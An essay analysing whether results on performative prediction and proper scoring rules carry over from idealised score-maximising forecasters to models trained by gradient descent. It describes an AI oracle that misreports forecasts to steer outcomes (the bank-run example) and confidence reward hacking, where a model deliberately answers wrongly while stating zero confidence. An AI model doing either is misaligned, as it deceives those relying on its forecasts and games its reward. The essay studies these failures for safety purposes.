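# Do Theorems About Score-Maximising Experts Apply to Predictors Trained by Gradient Descent?

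## Scoring rules and the expert the theorems assume

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the rule assigns a score based on that probability and whether it rained. Statisticians developed the theory from the 1950s on, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that it found applications in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s. Its central question is which rules give forecasters an incentive to announce what they believe.

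The theorems concern an idealised forecaster, the expert, who has beliefs and reports whichever forecast has the highest expected score. In AI safety, some researchers have proposed building powerful AI as an "oracle", a system that makes forecasts and pursues no goals of its own, and a scoring rule is a natural objective for such a system. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the expert will generally misreport its beliefs when its forecasts can influence the outcomes. A model trained by gradient descent also produces forecasts, and its training loss is often a scoring rule, but this does not make it the expert, so a theorem about the expert may not hold for the model.

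### Rules that reward honesty

An expert believes that an event has probability q and reports probability p. The expected score, S(p, q), is q times the score for p if the event happens, plus (1 − q) times the score for p if it does not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, p = q. The rule is strictly proper if, for every q, all other reports have a lower expected score.

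Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An expert who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Two strictly proper rules matter most for what follows. The quadratic rule, which goes back to Brier in 1950, starts from 1 and subtracts the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Its expected value is

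S(p, q) = 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

An expert who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and 0.78 from reporting 0.8. The logarithmic rule dates back at least to Good in 1952. Its score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Developers train language models on the negative of this score, called cross-entropy loss. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

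A little algebra splits the quadratic score into two penalties:

S(p, q) = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the equivalent Brier loss in the same way, into the squared error of the report and the variance of the outcome, which is largest for a coin flip and zero for a certainty. As long as the forecast doesn't affect q, the expert controls only the error and does best by making it zero.

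### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Most of the theory assumes that a forecast does not affect what it predicts. Boeken and colleagues found this assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who ruled out any influence on the event by the forecaster or the principal (the party that asks for the forecast). Forecasts of bank runs, elections and traffic jams can easily violate it. Machine-learning researchers have called such forecasts performative since Perdomo and three co-authors took up the subject in 2020.

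The response function f(p) gives the true probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p. If the forecast has no influence on the event, f is constant and a strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal, as before. If it has some influence, the expert has no single belief to report, because its belief about the event depends on what it is about to announce. The natural standard of honesty is then a fixed point, a forecast with f(p) = p, which is accurate once announced.

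Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the idea to Grunberg and Modigliani and to Simon, who in 1954 used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to answer doubts about whether anyone could correctly predict social events in public. With two outcomes, the theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal.

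Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast therefore prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen, so no forecast can be right. There may also be more than one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers who withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. An honest forecaster could announce any of the three, and its choice would affect whether the bank survives.

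The expert instead announces the forecast p that maximises S(p, f(p)), the expected score when the forecast's effect on the outcome is counted. Such a forecast is performatively optimal, but it need not be a fixed point.

### A worked example

Let the response function be

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7)

Raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by two and a half. The only fixed point is 0.70. The quadratic scores of some possible reports are as follows.

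| Report p | True probability f(p) | Squared error | Outcome variance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7000 | 0.0000 | 0.2100 | 0.7900 |
| 0.75 | 0.7125 | 0.0014 | 0.2048 | 0.7938 |
| 0.80 | 0.7250 | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | 0.7950 |
| 0.90 | 0.7500 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.7900 |
| 1.00 | 0.7750 | 0.0506 | 0.1744 | 0.7750 |

The best report is 0.80. The expert knows that the true probability will then be 0.725, but reports 0.80 because its expected score is 0.795, compared with 0.790 for an honest report. Overstating the forecast makes it less accurate, but also makes the event easier to predict, which raises the expected score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it. A report of 0.90, which is 15 percentage points above the resulting probability, has the same expected score as the honest report.

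The expert exaggerates because, close to the fixed point, the squared error grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the variance falls roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. A small step away from the honest report therefore improves the expected score. The expert stops where a further step would add as much squared error as it removes variance.

For any straight-line response with fixed point p∗ and slope a below 1/2, setting the derivative of S(p, f(p)) to zero gives

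p = (2p∗(1 − a) − a) / (2 − 4a)

with any result below 0 or above 1 clipped to the nearest end of the range. The same formula reads more easily as a distance from the fixed point: p − p∗ = a(p∗ − 1/2) / (1 − 2a). The shift vanishes if the forecast has no influence (a = 0) or if the fixed point is exactly one half, where a small move in either direction makes almost no difference to the variance. Otherwise a positive slope pushes the report away from one half, towards whichever outcome is already the likelier. With p∗ = 0.7 the report reaches 1 at a slope of 0.375. From a slope of 1/2 upwards the score has no interior peak at all, and the best report is 0 or 1.

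A negative slope, as with a warning that people heed, reverses the exaggeration. With a = −0.25 and p∗ = 0.7, the expert reports about 0.67, understating the event's probability in order to raise it to about 0.71.

The logarithmic rule produces the same kind of error. In the world of the table, an expert scored by it would report about 0.77, and the true probability would then be about 0.72. This error is smaller than under the quadratic rule but has the same sign. The distortion can also be large. In the bank-run example, the quadratic rule gives the honest forecast of 10% an expected score of 0.91. Announcing a run as certain raises its probability to 0.946 and earns an expected score of 0.946, the highest available, so the expert would announce the run.

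### How general the failure is

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule is both strictly proper and indifferent to what happens in the world. For every strictly proper rule, and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, yet some other report scores higher than the fixed point. The function can even dampen the forecast's influence, with a slope below 1.

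Their proof starts from the extreme case in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p everywhere. The expert can then report any probability p honestly and earn an expected score of S(p, p). Gneiting and Raftery had shown that S(p, p) is a strictly convex function of p for every strictly proper rule that meets mild regularity conditions. From any interior point, a strictly convex function rises in at least one direction, so some other forecast scores strictly more than p∗. The proof then changes the response function very slightly, so that only p∗ is still a fixed point. Expected scores vary continuously with this change, so if it is small enough, the other forecast still scores more than p∗, although it is no longer quite accurate.

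That establishes the failure for specially built worlds. A second theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues concerns typical ones. Write G(p) for the honest score S(p, p) and g for its slope. At a performatively optimal report strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of the score must vanish:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) = 0

If the report is also a fixed point, the first term drops out and f′(p)g(p) must be zero. Either the report has no marginal influence at that point, or the fixed point is at the minimum of G, which is at p = 1/2 for the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that each case has probability zero if the response function f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution. The result requires that the scoring rule and the response functions be twice differentiable, and that the values and slopes of f have a bounded joint density.

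The theorem's "almost never" applies to forecasts that have influence, because the density condition excludes a world in which f has a positive chance of being flat. The theorem does not establish how many forecasts have influence. It also does not cover reports of exactly 0 or 1, which can be both honest and optimal.

The same equation yields a limit on the error. For two outcomes,

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| · |g(p)| / g′(p)

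so the expert's inaccuracy is at most proportional to its influence. Under the quadratic rule the right-hand side is the slope of f times the distance of the report from one half. The example above meets this limit exactly: 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, the gap between 0.80 and 0.725. A slope of 1/4 can never produce an error above 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule the error is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope of f.

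If the slope of f never exceeds some L below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most its error divided by 1 − L. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues constructed response functions for which the best report is almost as far from the fixed point as two probabilities can be. The report is nearly accurate in these cases because it has moved the outcome's probability close to the reported value. A good record of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has not influenced the outcome.

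To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated worlds with five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They drew random 5 × 5 matrices whose columns were probability distributions, and multiplied each matrix by the forecast to get the true distribution. Of 1,000 such worlds, they excluded 52 that took longer than two minutes to solve. In the remaining 948, the mean inaccuracy was 0.100 in L2 distance (the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities), with a median of 0.076 and an upper quartile of 0.138. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Reports were on average 0.152 from the fixed point. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

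These figures are best read as an illustration. Because each column is drawn independently, confident forecasts of two different outcomes lead to unrelated futures. Few real forecasts have that much influence, although a widely read forecast about a bank might.

### What the proofs assume

All of these results are about the expert, and the expert has three properties.

First, the expert has beliefs. Honesty means that a report matches a belief, and Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume that one can ascribe such beliefs to an AI model. Second, the expert knows the response function, which the principal does not. It can be uncertain about the world, since it can average over whatever it is unsure of, but it must have a view of what would follow each possible announcement. Third, the expert cares only about its expected score, so it compares all the reports it could make, taking into account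 how each would affect the outcome, and picks the one that scores highest in expectation.

The setting also requires somebody to check the outcome and pay the expert the score. This condition is easy to overlook because it is natural with human forecasters. Under the theory, an expert who expects no payment has no reason to choose one report over another.

The misreporting depends mainly on the third property. Suppose a forecaster in the table's example instead set each new report to the true probability that its last report produced. Starting from 0.80, it would move to 0.725, then to about 0.706, and settle at 0.70. This forecast is performatively stable, meaning that it scores best against the outcome distribution it produces. The scoring rule, the response function and the forecaster's knowledge of how often the event occurs are the same as before, but changing how it chooses a report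 has removed the misreporting.

### From the expert to a trained model

Gneiting and Raftery describe two uses for scoring rules. The first is to elicit a forecast from a person who wants a high score. The second is estimation, in which a statistician chooses the model parameters that give the highest average score on a sample of past observations. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models, is the special case that uses the logarithmic rule. In estimation the statistician maximises the score, and the model contains no forecaster who wants a high one.

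Training a neural network appears to belong to the second use. The network is a large formula with millions or billions of numerical parameters, called weights. In gradient descent, the training program starts with more or less random weights, runs the network on a batch of examples, and computes the loss on its outputs. It then computes the gradient, which gives how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't require the network to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, or check whether the network represents its score at all. The final weights are ones that did well on the training examples. They may or may not contain something like the expert's deliberation, which could have developed if it lowered the loss during training.

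Oesterheld and colleagues recognise both readings of their own mathematics. One can take f as the beliefs of a capable forecaster, as most of their paper does, or as the process that generates a model's training data. The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scoring rule, so anyone who wants to apply a theorem about the expert to a particular trained predictor has to ask, in this order:

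1. Can the model's forecasts affect the outcomes that score them during training? A model that learns to predict text written years earlier cannot change that text, and the response function is flat.
2. If they can, what does the training method reward? Some methods adjust the forecast while treating the outcome distribution as a constant, a device that programmers call a stop-gradient. Others give the forecast credit for moving the outcome, as the expert's own reasoning does.
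3. Which predictions go unscored? Nobody observes what would have followed an action that the principal did not take, and most forecasts that a model makes after training has ended never enter a loss.
4. What has the model learned to aim at, if it aims at anything? Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a learned model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training set the right incentives. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor that would have no stake in the outcome at all. They would train it on a fixed dataset, so that the consequences of its answers never feed back into training, and they argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.
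5. How far ahead does it optimise? The expert in the theorems cares about one score. A model that cared about its later scores as well could sacrifice accuracy now for easier questions later.
6. Does a scoring rule designed for the expert do its work as a training loss? Some rules shrink the expert's misreporting by changing which report it prefers, and a model that never chooses reports by their expected scores has no such preference to change.

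## Training on forecasts that cannot affect the outcome

When a model trains on records of the past, the response function is flat, and the expert's reason for misreporting disappears. "Propriety" then refers to two different claims. The familiar claim, about incentives, is that the expert does best by reporting its belief. The second, about minimisation, is that the function from questions to probabilities with the lowest expected loss gives each question the true probability of its outcome. This second claim belongs to estimation and involves no expert.

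### Why the minimiser needs no beliefs

Let x be a question, y its outcome (1 or 0), q(x) the probability that y = 1 given x, and p(x) the model's output. Averaging the squared loss over all questions gives

E[(p(x) − y)²] = E[(p(x) − q(x))²] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))]

This is the earlier split into squared error and outcome variance, averaged over questions. The model's weights affect only the first term on the right, which is zero when p(x) = q(x) for essentially every question and positive otherwise. The same result holds for every strictly proper rule, because p(x) = q(x) has the best expected score on each question and therefore on average.

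A program might consist of a single number w, which it outputs every morning as the chance of rain. If it rained on 70% of the days on record, the gradient of the average squared loss is 2(w − 0.7). Gradient descent with small steps then takes w to 0.7 from any starting point, even though it would be odd to say that the program has an opinion about the weather.

The expert would also announce 0.7 if it knew only the record. Good forecasts of fixed outcomes are therefore no evidence about whether a model is a score-maximiser.

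### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation compares all possible functions, but a real model can represent only some of them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the result fails for this reason. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The best curve has the lowest proper loss the model can reach, but it is badly calibrated, because events it gives 70% happen half the time and events it gives 90% always happen.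 The model could also have given a constant forecast of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

A model with limited capacity can still be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss can't be lowered by relabelling its forecasts, for instance by replacing every 70% with 50%. If the events rated at 70% happen half the time, that change lowers any strictly proper loss, but no relabelling helps if the frequencies already match the forecasts. For the squared loss, they also prove that if relabelling that moves nearby forecasts by similar amounts could save at most 0.0001, a smoothed measure of the calibration error is at most 0.01. A model can therefore be close to calibrated even if its forecasts are far from the true probabilities and training stopped well short of the lowest possible loss.

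This may explain why large networks are often calibrated. A few extra layers can perform a simple relabelling, so a well-trained network has probably already made any gains available from one. Błasiok and colleagues present this step as a heuristic.

Too little data causes a different problem, because training can lower the loss on the training examples without lowering it on new ones, and calibration concerns new ones. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why the calibration of image classifiers worsened and then recovered. The small networks of the mid-2000s were well calibrated, but the larger ones of the following decade, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, were not. Recent classifiers are well calibrated again, since they train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new images.

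Some facts are also missing from the data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the example of birthdays, which follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining. The model can still be calibrated. A model that gives equal probability to 365 dates is right 1/365 of the time, as its probabilities imply, but it is useless as a source of birthdays.

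The derivation's most serious gap is that it guarantees nothing about unfamiliar questions, because the expected loss is an average over questions like those in training. Calibration may carry over to unfamiliar questions, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

### How reinforcement learning damaged calibration

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, uses the logarithmic score and a vast amount of data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, which reinforces outputs that earn a high reward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the same pattern for open-ended questions, measuring confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Pretrained models were remarkably well calibrated by this measure,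 although nobody had trained them for it. Reinforcement learning for instruction-following systematically broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason at length before answering.

A simple reward can produce this kind of damage. Suppose a model chooses answer a with probability pₐ, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is the sum of pₐqₐ, where qₐ is the chance that answer a is right. This is the improper rule from the previous section, and it has the same effect. The sum is largest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer, so training raises a 70% probability on that answer to 100%.

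*SanSi* (2026) describes a small repair, which is to subtract the stated probability from the reward. Let cₐ be 1 if answer a is correct and 0 otherwise. If the training program treats the reward cₐ − pₐ as a fixed number, the average update follows

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (cₐ − pₐ)²

On average, this form of reinforcement learning is therefore gradient descent on half the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. *SanSi* reports accuracies of 71.6% to 71.7% across three runs with reinforcement learning and 71.3% to 72.6% across three runs with a supervised loss. Calibration error was slightly lower with reinforcement learning in every run. So the damage comes from the reward, and reinforcement learning itself need not cause it.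 When forecasts can affect the outcome, the training method also matters.

### Proper scores as rewards

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to write an answer followed by a number for its confidence. Each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the reward was this score minus the squared difference between the score and the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating a confidence of p maximises the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state that probability.

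They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, to make many questions hard to answer, and trained the models on 20,000 questions from this version. They then tested the models on held-out HotpotQA questions and six unfamiliar datasets. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

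| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | Unfamiliar datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the second row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 on HotpotQA and almost exactly 1 elsewhere, which is the pattern produced by near-certain confidence in every answer. The Brier term removed most of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less, and lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. In a separate training run on mathematics problems, the Brier term cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with accuracy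 almost unchanged. The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

The model can still influence the outcome it forecasts in this case. The correct answer is fixed, but the model forecasts whether its own answer is correct, and it chooses that answer. Under a Brier penalty alone, a model could answer wrongly on purpose, state a confidence of zero and receive the maximum score. The expert in the bank-run example did much the same when it made the outcome easier to predict. The bonus for correctness removes this incentive under the Brier penalty but not under the logarithmic one, where an answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average and a deliberate error with a confidence of zero scores 0.

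Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues had warned of it but did not show it clearly in practical datasets. Tan and colleagues did show it on some questions, under rewards that leave an incentive for it. Rewards without that incentive were resistant to it. One therefore has to check which event the score is about before treating the response function as flat.

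Yes-or-no questions about world events avoid this problem, because the model doesn't choose the event. If nobody acts on the forecasts a model makes during training, it can't influence even events that haven't happened yet. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the entire reward for a model with 14 billion parameters. In one variant, a missing or malformed forecast received a reward of −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions with the same score and reports that their predictions improved over successive daily checkpoints.

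The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that one 14-billion-parameter model trained on proper scores matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The survey treats this as suggestive and calls for comparisons that hold data and computing power equal. In practice, programmers often set a minimum probability in a logarithmic score to avoid infinite penalties, but *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that the score is then no longer exactly proper.

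### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. They argue that false answers persist after training partly because developers optimise models for tests like these.

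One proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t, award one point for each right answer, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then has a positive expected score exactly when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

This remedy is closely related to the Brier reward. Tan and colleagues proved that adding up such tests over all thresholds, with any positive weighting that keeps the sum finite, gives a reward that favours both the best answer and an honest statement of confidence. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on threshold t, the sum is exactly the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used.

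Guessing remains common in leading models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures it with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of a model's questions not answered correctly that it got wrong, instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

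The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of one half for answering. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48, but the published figures imply that Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, about 65% against 58%, so a test that counted only correct answers would have ranked Opus 5.5 above Carbon.

These figures do not establish that rewards for correctness caused the guessing, because they don't include how the developers trained each model. They do show that a leading model need not guess this often. The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

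A guess would do less harm if the model marked it as a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers it collected had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedges help a reader a little, but the absence of a hedge is not a reliable sign that an answer is right.

### Does a calibrated model report a belief?

A model can be said to have beliefs if a belief is any internal state that tracks the evidence and shapes the model's output. Damani and colleagues have some evidence of such a state. When their model assessed the same answer several times, its stated confidence usually changed little. On HotpotQA, its confidences in rival answers to the same question added up to roughly 1, as probabilities should. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work that found signals of factual accuracy in the internal activity of language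 models, so a model may well contain something for its report to match.

The case for answering no is that calibration describes a batch of forecasts, while honesty relates each forecast to what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who knows every day whether it will rain but always announces 70% is withholding what it knows, yet it is perfectly calibrated, like the one-number rain program. A strictly proper loss would penalise the lost accuracy, but a calibration test would not detect the withholding.

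The sceptics are right that calibration alone cannot establish that a model has beliefs. Whether it has them hardly matters on questions like the training ones, where loss minimisation already explains the good forecasts, but it matters more on unfamiliar questions. An honest agent would still report its beliefs there, even if they were poor, so the calibration error of 0.21 is not evidence against the model having beliefs. A finding that is harder to reconcile with beliefs is that, on unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in rival answers added up to more than 1, which no single set of probabilities can do. However, each number came from a separate chain of reasoning, so a defender could reply that the model's belief changed from one chain to the next.

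## What a gradient step optimises when forecasts affect the outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes every forecast a model makes during training, and readers act on it before anyone knows the outcome. The response function then has a slope, and the expert would exaggerate. Whether training teaches a model to do the same depends on which derivative the training program computes. The standard derivative leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome.

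### The missing term

In one round of training, the model announces a forecast p. The event then happens (y = 1) with probability f(p), or doesn't (y = 0). The program computes the score S(p, y), differentiates it with respect to p, and moves p a small step in the direction that raises the score. The recorded y is a 1 or a 0, and the program has no formula linking it to p, so it treats y as a constant when it differentiates.

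Under the quadratic rule this derivative is 2(y − p). The average of y is f(p), so the average training step follows

2(f(p) − p)

The expert maximises S(p, f(p)), whose derivative is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

The extra term is the slope of f multiplied by S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), which is how much higher the score is if the event happens. The expert exaggerates only because of this term. In the worked example, where f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7), the term equals 0.1 at the honest forecast of 0.70, where the average training step is zero.

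In an Alignment Forum post, Treutlein and Hudson, who co-wrote Oesterheld's paper, describe the training objective with a stop-gradient, which leaves the value of f(p) unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. The stop-gradient doesn't have to be added explicitly, because drawing the outcome from the world and recording it has the same effect. Other training methods, such as policy gradients or selecting among whole training runs by score, can restore the gradient term this removes.

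For any smooth proper rule, the average step is g′(p)(f(p) − p), where g is the slope of the honest score. Under the logarithmic rule, g′(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so steps are larger near 0 and 1. The choice of rule affects the step's size, but the step always points from the forecast towards the true probability.

The table follows both derivatives from a forecast of 0.50, using the average step and a learning rate of 0.1.

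| Step | Outcome held fixed | Effect on the outcome included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.5300 | 0.5300 |
| 2 | 0.5555 | 0.5570 |
| 10 | 0.661 | 0.695 |
| 20 | 0.692 | 0.764 |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.798 |

The first steps are the same because a forecast of one half earns the same quadratic score whether or not the event happens. The paths then separate, one moving towards the fixed point at 0.70 and the other towards the expert's report of 0.80.

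Ordinary training would also undo an existing exaggeration. At a forecast of 0.80, the event happens with probability 0.725. The derivative is +0.4 when the event happens and −1.6 when it doesn't. The average is −0.15, so training lowers the forecast towards 0.70.

### Stable forecasts are the honest ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast p∗ performatively stable if it maximises S(p, f(p∗)) over all p, with f(p∗) held fixed. Training that holds the outcome fixed can stop at such a forecast.

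Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f. If the outcome probability is held at q = f(p∗), only the forecast p = q maximises the expected score. So p∗ maximises that score exactly when p∗ = f(p∗).

The worked example uses the biased coin with which Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from optimality. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25, and the forecast is 1/2 + θ. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), which gives a forecast of 0.70, and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), which gives 0.80.

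When forecasts influence the outcome only weakly, training with the outcome held fixed converges close to the forecast with the best expected score. When the influence is strong, it can converge to the forecast with the worst. Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the probability of the event f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5), whose only fixed point is one half. The expected quadratic score is then 0.75 + 0.6(p − 0.5)², so one half has the lowest expected score of any forecast, while announcing a certainty earns 0.90. Training with the outcome held fixed still converges to one half. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves a general version of this, in which the only stable model has the highest expected loss and the gap to the best model can be arbitrarily large. It is hard to describe training as maximising the score in these cases.

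The same contrast appears if two players share the work. One chooses the forecast p to maximise S(p, q), and the other chooses a belief q to match f(p). If they move simultaneously, Treutlein and Hudson show, the equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the reply, it picks the expert's report. They suggest that the players could be two parts of a single model trained on historical data, one that learned how the world works and one that learned to report what the first part implies. Such a model would have had no occasion to learn exaggeration, because exaggerating never paid on the historical data. (An agent that follows causal decision theory could end up at a fixed point as well.)

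### When training reaches a fixed point

Perdomo and colleagues study two procedures. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer releases a model, collects the outcomes, fits the best model to them, and releases the new model. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast for outcomes with probability f(p) is f(p), so each released forecast is f applied to the previous one. This procedure earlier brought 0.80 back to 0.70. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes one small gradient step between releases.

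Near a fixed point, repeated risk minimisation multiplies the remaining distance by the slope f′(p∗), so it converges if the slope lies between −1 and 1. Repeated gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies it by

1 − αg′(p∗)(1 − f′(p∗))

In the worked example this is 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to p∗ from nearby whenever f′(p∗) is below 1 and g′(p∗) is positive. The slope f′(p∗) has no lower limit, so the result also covers warnings that people heed, which can make the slope steeply negative. If f(p) = 0.5 − 1.5(p − 0.5), clipped to lie between 0 and 1, full retraining from 0.60 gives 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625 and then 1, after which it alternates between 0 and 1. Gradient steps from 0.60 with a learning rate of 0.1 halve the distance to 0.5 each time, giving 0.55, 0.525 and so on.

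With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues need the stricter condition that the strength of the influence is below the ratio of the scoring rule's smallest to its largest curvature at the fixed point. For the quadratic rule that ratio is 1. For the logarithmic rule with outcomes at 1%, 49% and 50%, it is about 0.03, which would exclude almost any real influence. The ratio seems to come from the method of proof, because influence below 1 is enough for sufficiently small steps when distance from the fixed point is measured in units adapted to the rule's curvature.

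These calculations use the average step, whereas real training uses one outcome at a time. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses "greedy deploy", which takes one sample, makes one gradient step and releases the updated model. This procedure converges to the stable point when the forecast's influence is weak relative to the curvature of the loss.

When the outcome depends linearly on the forecast, the developer can calculate the endpoint of retraining before reaching it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that three successive models are enough. The forecasts 0.80, 0.725 and 0.70625 fall by 0.075 and then by a quarter of that, so the slope is 0.25. The remaining falls add up to 0.00625, so the forecasts converge to 0.70.

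Hardt also proves that, for positive influence of any strength, a heavy enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge. But the penalty changes where it converges. Adding 0.1p² to the loss in the worked example makes the forecast settle at 0.62, when the event happens 68% of the time. Hardt's result preserves the ranking of alternatives, which may be enough for a video recommender, but a probability forecast needs the probability itself to be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid such penalties because the penalised score is improper even when forecasts have no influence.

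### Regret and training on the whole record

Low regret is a weaker requirement than convergence. A forecaster has low regret if its average score approaches that of a rival who saw each forecast P and knew f(P), but not the outcome. The rival is scored on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own reports, so it can do better only by being more accurate, not by bringing about a different outcome.

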